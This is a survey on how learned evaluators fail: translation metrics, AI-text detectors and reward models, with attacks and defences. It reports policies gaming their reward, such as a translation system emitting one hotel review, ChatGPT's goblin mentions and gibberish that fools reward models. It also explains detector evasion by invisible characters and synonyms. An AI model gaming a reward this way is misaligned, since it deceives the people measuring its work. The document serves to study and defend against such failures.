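Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found high-scoring nonsense without looking for it directly. They first trained translation systems on human translations in the ordinary way. They then used minimum risk training, in which the system writes 12 candidate translations of each sentence and a metric scores them. Training reduces the expected loss

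Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

where x is the source, y the reference and ŷ a candidate. The loss Δ is smaller when the metric's score is higher, so high-scoring candidates become more probable. Developers train chatbots on reward models in a similar way.

With BLEURT as the metric, the English-to-German system produced the same clumsy German text, praising a hotel's location and staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical text for another 386. BLEURT gives this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". The system's average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative.

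The German training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the system to produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT doesn't penalize them because of its own training data. BARTScore, by contrast, uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, and a German-to-English system trained on it often just repeated "Mallorca!".

Averaging BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the output by its entropy, which was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits with either combination. The maximum for 3,003 test sentences is log₂ 3,003, which is also 11.55 bits, so nearly every sentence must have received its own translation. Mixing in the ordinary training loss also prevented the collapse.

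Training on COMET caused no such collapse. However, Yan and colleagues recognised failures by a fall in the other metrics, so they would have missed a fault that all the metrics share.

### Slight damage and heavy penalties

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for translations that lose too many points. They took about 19,000 German-to-English translations from the 2012, 2017 and 2022 rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition, and attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET in four ways:

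- CLARE masks words and lets a language model fill the gaps.
- A genetic algorithm replaces words with near-synonyms.
- Input Reduction deletes words.
- DeepWordBug changes individual characters.

An altered translation qualified if the metric's score fell by more than one standard deviation and the text remained reasonably fluent, as measured by perplexity. CLARE produced a qualifying text for at least 98% of translations with BERTScore and BLEURT, but for about 20% with COMET. Deleting words produced one for about half of the translations with COMET.

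These figures can't yet be treated as error rates, because the edits may have made the translations worse. In one example, the reference was "Notice: I don't have an oven, just a large pot." The attack changed "pot" to "casserole" in a nearly perfect translation, and the COMET score, measured in standard deviations from its average, fell from 2.081 to −0.363. The new word slightly changes the meaning, so some drop is justified, but the score doesn't show how much.

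A similarity model can't settle the question either, because it does much the same job as the metric. If the two disagree, either could be wrong. A summary that contains only a full stop is clearly bad even without a rating, but a penalty can be recognized as excessive only by comparing it with the correct penalty.

Huang and Baldwin therefore asked ten fluent English speakers how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed. They collected at least three ratings for each of 2,800 pairs of original and altered translations. The raters saw both versions at once, with the altered words highlighted, which should have made them more severe, if anything. For the casserole sentence, the average human rating fell by 0.951, from 1.225 to 0.274, while COMET's score fell by 2.444. Nguyen and Raff's rule allows a model's output to move as far as the true value does, so only the remaining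 1.493 counts as COMET's error.

Comparing a metric's drop with the drop in human ratings is only approximate, because standard deviations of COMET scores and of human ratings are different units. Still, the metric's drop was significantly larger in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and attack. On the 2022 translations, which were the best, CLARE and the genetic algorithm also reduced COMET's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.4.

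Huang and Baldwin kept only edits that caused a large drop in the metric's score, and any scorer with random errors will look too harsh on cases chosen that way. Their experiment shows that a search can find edits that these metrics penalize too heavily, but not that the metrics are too harsh on ordinary translations.

They also tested BERTScore without human raters. They looked for edits where BERTScore scored the original and altered texts as similar to each other, but scored the altered text as clearly worse than the original when each was compared with the reference. The attacks found such contradictions in fewer than 6% of cases. Some of these are mild because the limits were close together, with a loss of less than 0.3 counted as "similar" and a loss of more than 0.4 counted as "worse".

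### Similarity models as constraints

The similarity models that synonym attacks use as constraints can fail in the same ways. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows that an attack may fool the similarity model instead of the intended target.

One model attacked in his experiments predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first. It correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly labeled the new pair a contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, the similarity model that TextFooler uses, gave the original and changed sentences a similarity of 0.93. Attacks commonly accept any change that scores above 0.5 or 0.8, so they would have counted the model's correct answer as an error.

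Morris uses the term "second-order adversarial example" for a text that fools the similarity model. To find more, he replaced at least three words in a text with antonyms and searched for versions that still scored as similar to the original. One film review had a similarity score of 0.92 after "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old".

Morris then compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore as constraints, which should let synonym attacks through and stop antonym attacks. He varied the similarity threshold, plotted the success rate of one attack against the other, and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that a useless constraint gets 0. Neither constraint was dependable, but the encoder did better in all nine tests, with areas from 0.38 to 0.73 compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for BERTScore. In one test the difference was only 0.001.

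At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are genuine errors by the target. However, the antonym attack is designed to fool the similarity model, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often a synonym attack fools it by accident. Human ratings are more direct evidence. In earlier work that Morris cites, people judged that only about 65% of the examples from two popular attacks kept their meaning.

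The hard-label attacks on film reviews may be more exposed to this problem than TextFooler, because they keep searching for higher similarity and so could exploit the similarity model's mistakes.

### Newer metrics

Recent metrics agree better with human raters on ordinary translations, but some still fail on very simple tests. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, gave several of them translations that deserve almost nothing. XCOMET is a successor to COMET, and MetricX is a metric from Google. GEMBA-ESA asks GPT-4, a model from 2023, to mark errors and give a score. Remedy-R, Tan and colleagues' own metric, is a language model that writes an assessment before its score. The average scores, with MetricX converted from its scale of −25 to 0, were:

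| Metric | Empty translation | Copy of the source | Wrong language | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 57% | 70% | 68% | 45% |
| XCOMET | 74% | 82% | 86% | 20% |
| MetricX-24 | 62% | 50% | 88% | 3% |
| GEMBA-ESA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 1% |
| Remedy-R, 7 billion parameters | 1% | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Remedy-R, 32 billion parameters | 0% | 3% | 8% | 1% |

XCOMET and MetricX did badly although their training included artificial examples of empty or invented translations. The metrics built on language models did much better, apart from the small Remedy-R, which gave high scores to untranslated text. These tests use fixed inputs and don't search for new ones that might fool a metric. They also leave out inserted instructions, which have fooled many language-model judges.

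Simple checks can catch most of these cases. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty text and for text in the wrong language. They found that when the task was to translate into Russian, COMET-22 gave Ukrainian output an average score of 0.797, compared with 0.853 for the Russian translations.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, built similar checks into training. They found that a translation system trained on this kind of metric, without references, could learn to repeat the source sentence in some languages. Their replacement reward is −25, the lowest MetricX score, if the output is in the wrong language. Otherwise it is

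reward = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment

Word alignment measures how many words in each sentence have a counterpart in the other, so the score falls if the system omits or adds something. After one system was trained with this score as its reward, its average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the training, rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

Combining metrics helps when their faults differ. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports that each attack on metrics for grammar correction typically worked against only one of them, and that averaging the metrics' rankings lowered the attacking systems' ranks. Averaging COMET-22, XCOMET and MetricX would barely help against translations in the wrong language, since all three score them highly.

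*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes an accidental test of summary metrics. The organisers discovered that 45 sets of minutes written by GPT-4 were for the wrong meetings, and almost every metric had given them much lower scores. Among the scores assigned by language models, only grammaticality did not distinguish these minutes from the rest, which is reasonable because minutes of the wrong meeting can still be grammatical.

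Subtler mistakes are harder for metrics to catch. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that 29% of all translations of social media posts in its test scored above 0.7 on XCOMET but received 1 or less from human raters, who gave error-free translations an average of 2.3. Many of the severe errors came from translating slang or cultural references word for word, which keeps the output close to the source but loses the meaning.

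## Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text score how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Schools use them on essays, and websites use them to find fake reviews. A faulty detector can get someone accused of cheating, whereas a faulty metric mostly misleads developers. People who pass off machine-written text as their own want to lower the score. Honest writers also need a low score, but an ordinary edit to their own text can raise it without their knowing.

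### Two families of detector

Some detectors need few or no training examples. They run the text through a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and compute a statistic from those probabilities. The simplest statistic is the average log-likelihood, which tends to be higher for AI-written text than for human writing because language models mostly choose probable words.

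The prompt complicates this. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the combination looks so surprising that the likelihood alone points to a human author. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related language model:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

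The numerator of the Binoculars score is the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is each token's probability. The denominator is the average −log p that one model gives to the other model's predictions at the same positions. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so its effect on the score largely cancels out. Human text averages about 1. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

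A low ratio means only that a language model could easily have produced the text. The US Constitution scores 0.76 because models have largely memorised it.

The other family consists of classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes them as still the most common approach, but notes that they often perform worse on texts unlike their training data. The experiments below include two of them, a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers and RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing model.

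### AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold

Researchers most often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is easy to compare detectors that score on different scales. But a teacher needs a threshold to decide about individual essays.

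The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is closer to the problem a teacher faces when deciding whether a student used AI. Researchers set the detector's threshold so that 1% of human texts score above it, then measure the share of machine texts that do. They choose a low false positive rate because a false accusation can do serious harm.

An edit can improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose that 80 human texts score 0.2, another 19 score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 flags one of the 100. Someone then edits ten machine texts:

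| | Scores of the machine texts | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Seven at 0.95, three at 0.3 | (7 × 100 + 3 × 80) / 1,000 = 0.94 | 70% |
| After the edit | Five at 0.95, five at 0.6 | (5 × 100 + 5 × 99) / 1,000 = 0.995 | 50% |

The edit raised the scores of three machine texts above those of nearly all the human texts, which increased the AUROC. It also lowered two scores below the threshold, so the detector caught fewer machine texts.

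*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) objects that AUROC gives full weight to performance at false positive rates that nobody would accept in practice. A high AUROC can therefore hide poor detection at low false positive rates. In *DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a detector based on entropy had an AUROC of 0.999 on medical abstracts and 0.982 on legal texts written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 89.2% of the abstracts and none of the legal texts.

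### Altering human text as well

Most robustness tests alter the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. But people also run their writing through grammar checkers and reformat it, and it picks up invisible characters. Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore made the same alterations to both kinds of text in *Attacking Only Half the Data*.

One study tested nine detectors, seven based on probabilities and two trained classifiers. It used 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written texts from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. It applied eleven kinds of alteration to the RAID texts and seven to the DetectRL texts, for 162 combinations of detector and alteration.

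Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on half the unaltered human texts, and was checked on the other half. The Binoculars threshold for RAID flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human texts (0.8%) and 531 of the 720 machine texts (74%). Each threshold then stayed fixed while the texts were altered.

Each alteration has two AUROCs. The one-sided figure compares altered machine texts with unaltered human texts, and the two-sided figure compares them with human texts altered in the same way. Shill and Nandi also measured how far an alteration a moves the scores of a class C, either human or machine:

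Δ_a(C) = average over x in C of [S(x_a) − S(x)] / [S̄(M) − S̄(H)]

S(x) is a text's score before the alteration, and S(x_a) is its score afterwards. Higher scores mean more machine-like text. S̄(M) and S̄(H) are the average scores of unaltered machine and human texts. A shift of 1 means that the text's score changed by the difference between these two averages.

On a scale where unaltered human text averages 0 and unaltered machine text averages 1, inserting zero-width characters, which are invisible on the page, raised the averages to 2.3 for human text and 2.4 for machine text. The altered machine text therefore stands out far more than before from unaltered human text, but hardly at all from human text altered in the same way.

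The results for RAID follow this pattern:

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Altered machine texts caught | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

After the attack, the log-likelihood detector flagged nearly everything, even though its one-sided AUROC rose to nearly 1. The invisible characters probably become easy to predict after many repetitions, which raises the average likelihood of any text that contains them. RADAR's AUROC also rose, but the share of machine text it caught fell from 24% to zero.

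On DetectRL, the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human texts. When Shill and Nandi ran the Fast-DetectGPT detector with the larger Falcon models instead of GPT-Neo, its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but the share of altered human texts it flagged also rose, from 2% to 99.9%.

Across both collections, one-sided AUROC rose after the alteration in 39 of the 162 combinations, and 31 of these increases were significant. No increase was significant when both kinds of text were altered.

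The figures near 100% come from an extreme case, in which the insertions were so dense that practically no three-character sequence from the original survived. A writer who copies one stray invisible character from a web page is probably at much less risk.

### Paraphrases and synonyms

DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, became a standard test because it defeated the detectors of its time. In Shill and Nandi's RAID experiment, it raised the one-sided AUROC of five detectors, but each of the nine detectors caught a smaller share of machine texts. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share it caught fell from 74% to 68%. On DetectRL, five detectors, including Binoculars, caught more machine text after paraphrasing. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* also reports that rewriting often made the signs of machine authorship stronger. However, paraphrasers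 trained to evade detectors still succeed.

DIPPER's effect also depends on how many false positives are acceptable. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) reports that Binoculars caught 80.8% of paraphrased RAID texts at a false positive rate of 5%. Shill and Nandi's figure of 68% is for a rate of 1%. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) reports that Binoculars caught 45.9% at a rate of 0.1%. The three samples differ, but the stricter threshold probably explains most of the decline.

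Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms did more damage than paraphrasing, although it kept the meaning slightly better by an automatic measure of similarity. The damage fell mainly on the probability-based detectors:

| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | Caught with synonyms | Shift of machine texts | Shift of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | −0.74 | −0.30 |
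| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 22% | −1.01 | −0.68 |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 17% | −0.14 | −0.05 |

A language model usually chooses the most probable words, so almost any synonym is less probable than the word it replaces. Human writers choose improbable words more often, so synonyms make their text less predictable by a smaller amount. Shill and Nandi suggest that the trained classifiers respond to word choice and style rather than predictability, and a synonym leaves these mostly intact.

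The averaging in probability-based scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with a surprise (−log p) of 2. Replacing five of them with tokens that have a surprise of 12 raises the average from 2 to 2.5. Li and colleagues limit this effect by capping each token's contribution. With a cap of 6, the average would rise only to 2.2.

One test of capping used machine-written texts in which human passages had replaced a fifth of the words. At a false positive rate of 5%, capping raised the share of these texts that the detector Binoculars caught from 58.8% to 85.7%. But its gains on the altered texts in the RAID benchmark were below one percentage point, so capping may help more with mixed authorship than with deliberate edits.

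Even after synonym replacement, Binoculars caught 30% of the machine texts, a higher share than either trained classifier caught among the unaltered texts, although the trained classifiers' detection rates fell less. Every probability-based detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the human texts altered with synonyms.

The model that wrote the text can matter more than any of these edits. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUROC of Binoculars by 0.181. On unedited text, its AUROC was 1.000 for ChatGPT but 0.430, worse than guessing, for one set of texts by MPT, an older open model. A robustness figure therefore means little without a list of the models that wrote the machine texts.

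### Cleaning the text first

A developer can undo some alterations by cleaning each text before scoring it. Shill and Nandi removed zero-width characters, reduced repeated spaces to one, and replaced letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble. They also applied a standard Unicode conversion that turns variant forms of a character into its plain form.

Removing zero-width characters restored 97% of the affected texts exactly. Every detector again caught about as much machine text as before the attack, and the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Cleaning returned detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level for lookalike letters in RAID, and to between 90% and 100% for extra spaces. It can't reverse synonyms or paraphrases, because nothing in the text marks which words have changed.

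This cleaning needs only a table of characters, whereas Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano's repair of disguised insults needed a list of toxic terms. A longer table isn't necessarily better. Shill and Nandi's own table has 47 entries, while Unicode's full list has 1,861 that map to basic Latin characters. The full list altered 15% of the original RAID texts, compared with 3% for the short table, and with it four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts.

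Cui and colleagues confirmed the benefit of cleaning text at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Cleaning raised the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 4.2% to 56.3% when the attack used lookalike letters, and from 2.0% to 62.0% when it used zero-width characters. The detector flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts both before and after cleaning. When the attack used synonyms, Binoculars caught only 14.5% of machine texts even after cleaning.

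Different thresholds probably explain why Binoculars caught only 2.0% of texts with zero-width characters in Cui and colleagues' experiment but 80% in Shill and Nandi's. Binoculars flags texts whose ratio is low. The altered machine texts in Cui and colleagues' experiment had an average ratio of 0.85, which is below Shill and Nandi's cut-off of 0.869 but above Cui and colleagues' stricter cut-off of about 0.80. The same edit can therefore appear to help or defeat a detector, depending on the threshold.

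Cui and colleagues also trained a DeBERTa-v3 classifier on RAID texts, including altered machine texts. It detected 82.8% of machine texts overall and 99% of those with lookalike or zero-width characters. Since it did best on these altered texts, it may have learned to treat the characters as a sign of machine authorship. If so, it would also flag human writing that contains them, but only a test that includes such writing would reveal this.

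### Writers at risk

Editing with a language model is a more ordinary risk than invisible characters. When a language model polished the human texts in DetectRL, the nine detectors flagged between 5% and 14% of them at thresholds meant to flag 1%. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, led RADAR to flag 37% of human texts. In a one-sided test, this would have looked like an improvement, because RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, but the two-sided AUROC was 0.554.

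Some of these may not be errors, because a language model chose some of the words in a polished essay, so the correct score may have changed too. But a school that allows help with grammar and forbids generated essays would still be accusing students who followed its rules.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which language models wrote 1,000. If Binoculars performed as it did on unaltered DetectRL texts, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate would catch 730 of the machine-written essays and flag 90 human-written ones, so about one in nine flagged essays would be human-written. If the students who wrote the other 9,000 essays had all polished them with a language model, the detector would flag 14% of those essays, or 1,260.

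Some detectors also become less reliable on short texts. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of full-length human texts, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false positive rate at 1% on these short texts, but the share of machine texts it detected fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars' results changed little.

A writer's first language can also affect a detector's accuracy. Hans and colleagues cite a study in which commercial detectors flagged between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of a different set of essays by English learners.

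The nine detectors in Shill and Nandi's experiment are public research models, so their error rates may not apply to the commercial products that many universities use. One of those products, Turnitin, led to an accusation that reached a New York court in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Turnitin gave an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student, an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it, and two other detectors that his parents tried put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. Adelphi University recorded a violation and required him to attend a plagiarism workshop. CBS News reported in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* that a second alleged offence could have meant expulsion.

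In January 2026, the court annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. It did not decide who had written the essay. The judge held that a later email from the professor had undermined the accusation, and that the university had failed to consider the results from the other two detectors. The official who issued the finding had also decided the appeal.

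## Reward models

A language model trained on a reward model's scores learns to exploit the reward model's errors without anyone intending it, because training reinforces answers that score too high just as it reinforces good ones. In attacks on essay graders and detectors, people have to look for the errors on purpose.

### How training becomes a search

A reward model R learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Its training minimises

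loss = −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The reward model then replaces the human raters during reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares them with each other:

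advantage of answer i = (R_i − group's mean) / group's standard deviation

If four answers score 3, 4, 4 and 9, only the last has a positive advantage, so training makes its tokens more probable. If the 9 was a mistake, the policy learns to exploit that mistake.

Training therefore works like a score-based attack with a very large number of queries. The translation system that wrote hotel reviews exploited BLEURT in this way. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model.

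*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective.

A fairly harmless reward error reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the chatbot's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the mentions also spread to responses written without that personality.

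Reward hacking differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well only on its training examples, whereas a policy that hacks its reward also scores higher on new prompts. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models that the problem is what the score measures.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the pairs of responses used to train smaller reward models, and policies were then trained to maximize the smaller models' scores. During this training, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell.

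### Adv-RM: using a second opinion

Developers would prefer to find a reward model's errors before a policy does. An automatic search for answers that score too high needs some way of telling that an answer is bad, and asking people about every candidate would be expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning with this reward:

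R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the score from the target and R₂ the score from the second model, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T is the target's average score for the untrained attacker's answers to the same prompt. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, and C is a constant meant to keep answers that miss the threshold below those that pass it. With λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25, three invented answers would earn:

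| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 12 = −10.5 |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −2 | −2 | −2 − 25 = −27 |
| Bad, but the target scores it high | 1 | −2 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

Disagreement between reward models can serve as a proxy for low quality. Two models trained on the same pairs give mostly similar scores to answers that resemble those pairs. Their scores for very unusual answers depend more on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples, so a large disagreement suggests that an answer is unusual. Bukharin and colleagues assume that such answers are usually worse than ordinary ones. The large λ also steers the attacker away from answers that both models score highly but to different degrees.

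They tested the assumption with a gold reward model. Among ordinary answers, disagreement barely correlated with the gold score (−0.05), but among the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore informative when it is large but mostly noise when it is small. This is also evidence against a simpler defence, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement from every reward during training.

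In this controlled setting, an attack counted as a strict success if the target model scored an answer above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts and TextFooler on none. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, which rarely turns a good answer into a bad one, so its edits seldom make the two models disagree seriously.

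Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model ranked the adversarial answer above another answer but the judge ranked it below.

| Target | TextFooler, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | What the target rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
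| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 83% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | 82% | Missing punctuation |

The human figures come from four people who rated 50 samples per method. The gap between 83% and 24% suggests that the adversarial answers sometimes fooled the language-model judge too. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so attackers seem to need a separate search for each model.

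### Retraining on the attacks

Each adversarial answer can become a training example without a human label. Bukharin and colleagues kept the answers that passed the threshold and produced unusually large disagreement. They paired each with an ordinary answer that had scored above average, and marked the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

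Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the controlled setting, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one trained on the ordinary model, so the main benefit was that training could continue longer without making the policy worse. The evidence from real preference data is weaker because all the judges were models, including the Llama-Nemotron reward model that Adv-RM had successfully attacked.

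Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The method can also miss errors that both reward models share.

### TOMPA: answers in gibberish

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a chatbot, so it searches mainly among answers a chatbot might write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an attack called TOMPA.

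A language model writes tokens as numbers, and a tokenizer converts them into text. TOMPA changes the numbers in between:

1. The attacking model writes an ordinary answer to a prompt.
2. A fixed mapping assigns a new token to each token in the answer.
3. The reward model's tokenizer turns the result into text, which is now gibberish.
4. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the original prompt.
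5. GRPO uses the score to change how likely the attacker is to write the original tokens.

The mapping is fixed, so if it turns "the" into "Concat" and "dog" into "seventeen", "the dog" always becomes "Concat seventeen". This lets the attacker learn which ordinary words produce gibberish that scores well. The attack uses only the scores and requires no second reward model. Each training step uses eight answers to each of 64 prompts, or 512 queries.

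Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. One keeps the token numbers but decodes them with another model's vocabulary, so that token 500 in Qwen's vocabulary becomes token 500 in Llama's. The other shuffles a single vocabulary at random and keeps the same shuffle throughout training.

The attacks targeted two reward models from the Skywork family. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test for reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its answer higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Each success rate for the trained attackers is based on 800 answers.

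| Answers | Llama-based: mean reward | Success | Qwen-based: mean reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with scraps of several languages. The reward model gave this text a score of 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

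The shuffled-vocabulary attack scores an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5. Under the formula used to train reward models, that gap implies odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

The high scores depend on particular patterns that reinforcement learning found. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any text unlike its training data. Shuffling alone doesn't explain the result either, because before training, shuffled answers averaged −18.15 and only 9 of 800 scored higher than GPT-5's.

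It is less clear what those patterns are. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the answers from the other mapping, the average reward stayed at about 7 or below for lengths up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048. They conclude that the effect depends on length. But truncating an answer also removes its ending, so the last 256 tokens might matter more than the total length.

### Does gibberish matter in practice?

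Zhang and colleagues see a fundamental vulnerability in using reward models as training targets, and suggest training reward models on TOMPA's examples. But gibberish is much easier to find with TOMPA than in ordinary training, because TOMPA's mapping makes the attacker produce gibberish from the start and the attack has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In ordinary training with a reward model, developers often subtract such a penalty:

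objective = average reward − β × D_KL(policy ‖ starting model)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p / p₀) over the policy's answers, where p is the probability of an answer under the policy and p₀ its probability under the starting model. An answer that the starting model would almost never write therefore adds a lot to D_KL if the policy writes it often.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated the cost for a high-scoring string that they found by searching against a reward model called Starling. The logarithm of its probability under the starting model, a Llama 2 chatbot, was −1,339.7. A policy that used the string for 1% of its answers would have a divergence of

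0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. At β = 0.05, a value that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives for one open-source training library, the penalty would be 0.67. The string would pay only if β were below about 0.002.

TOMPA's rewards are much higher, but its answers are longer. At the same divergence per token, using a 2,048-token answer 1% of the time would add about 206 to the divergence and gain 0.26 in reward over GPT-5's average. The gain would exceed the divergence penalty only if β were below about 0.0013. This estimate is rough, and repetitive gibberish would add less divergence because its later tokens are easier to predict.

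Penalizing a policy for diverging from the starting model can't protect against every reward model error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the starting model and being no more useful. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, although one result was ambiguous.

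Many developers have also stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi's models from K2 to K3 leave it out. Such recipes rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, which are much less prone to this problem. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

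Even without a penalty, an ordinary policy is unlikely to find TOMPA's gibberish, because it learns only from its own answers and a fluent model almost never writes random programming terms. The results can still be strange. Lambert mentions early chatbots that repeated "Javascript" over and over after too much training.

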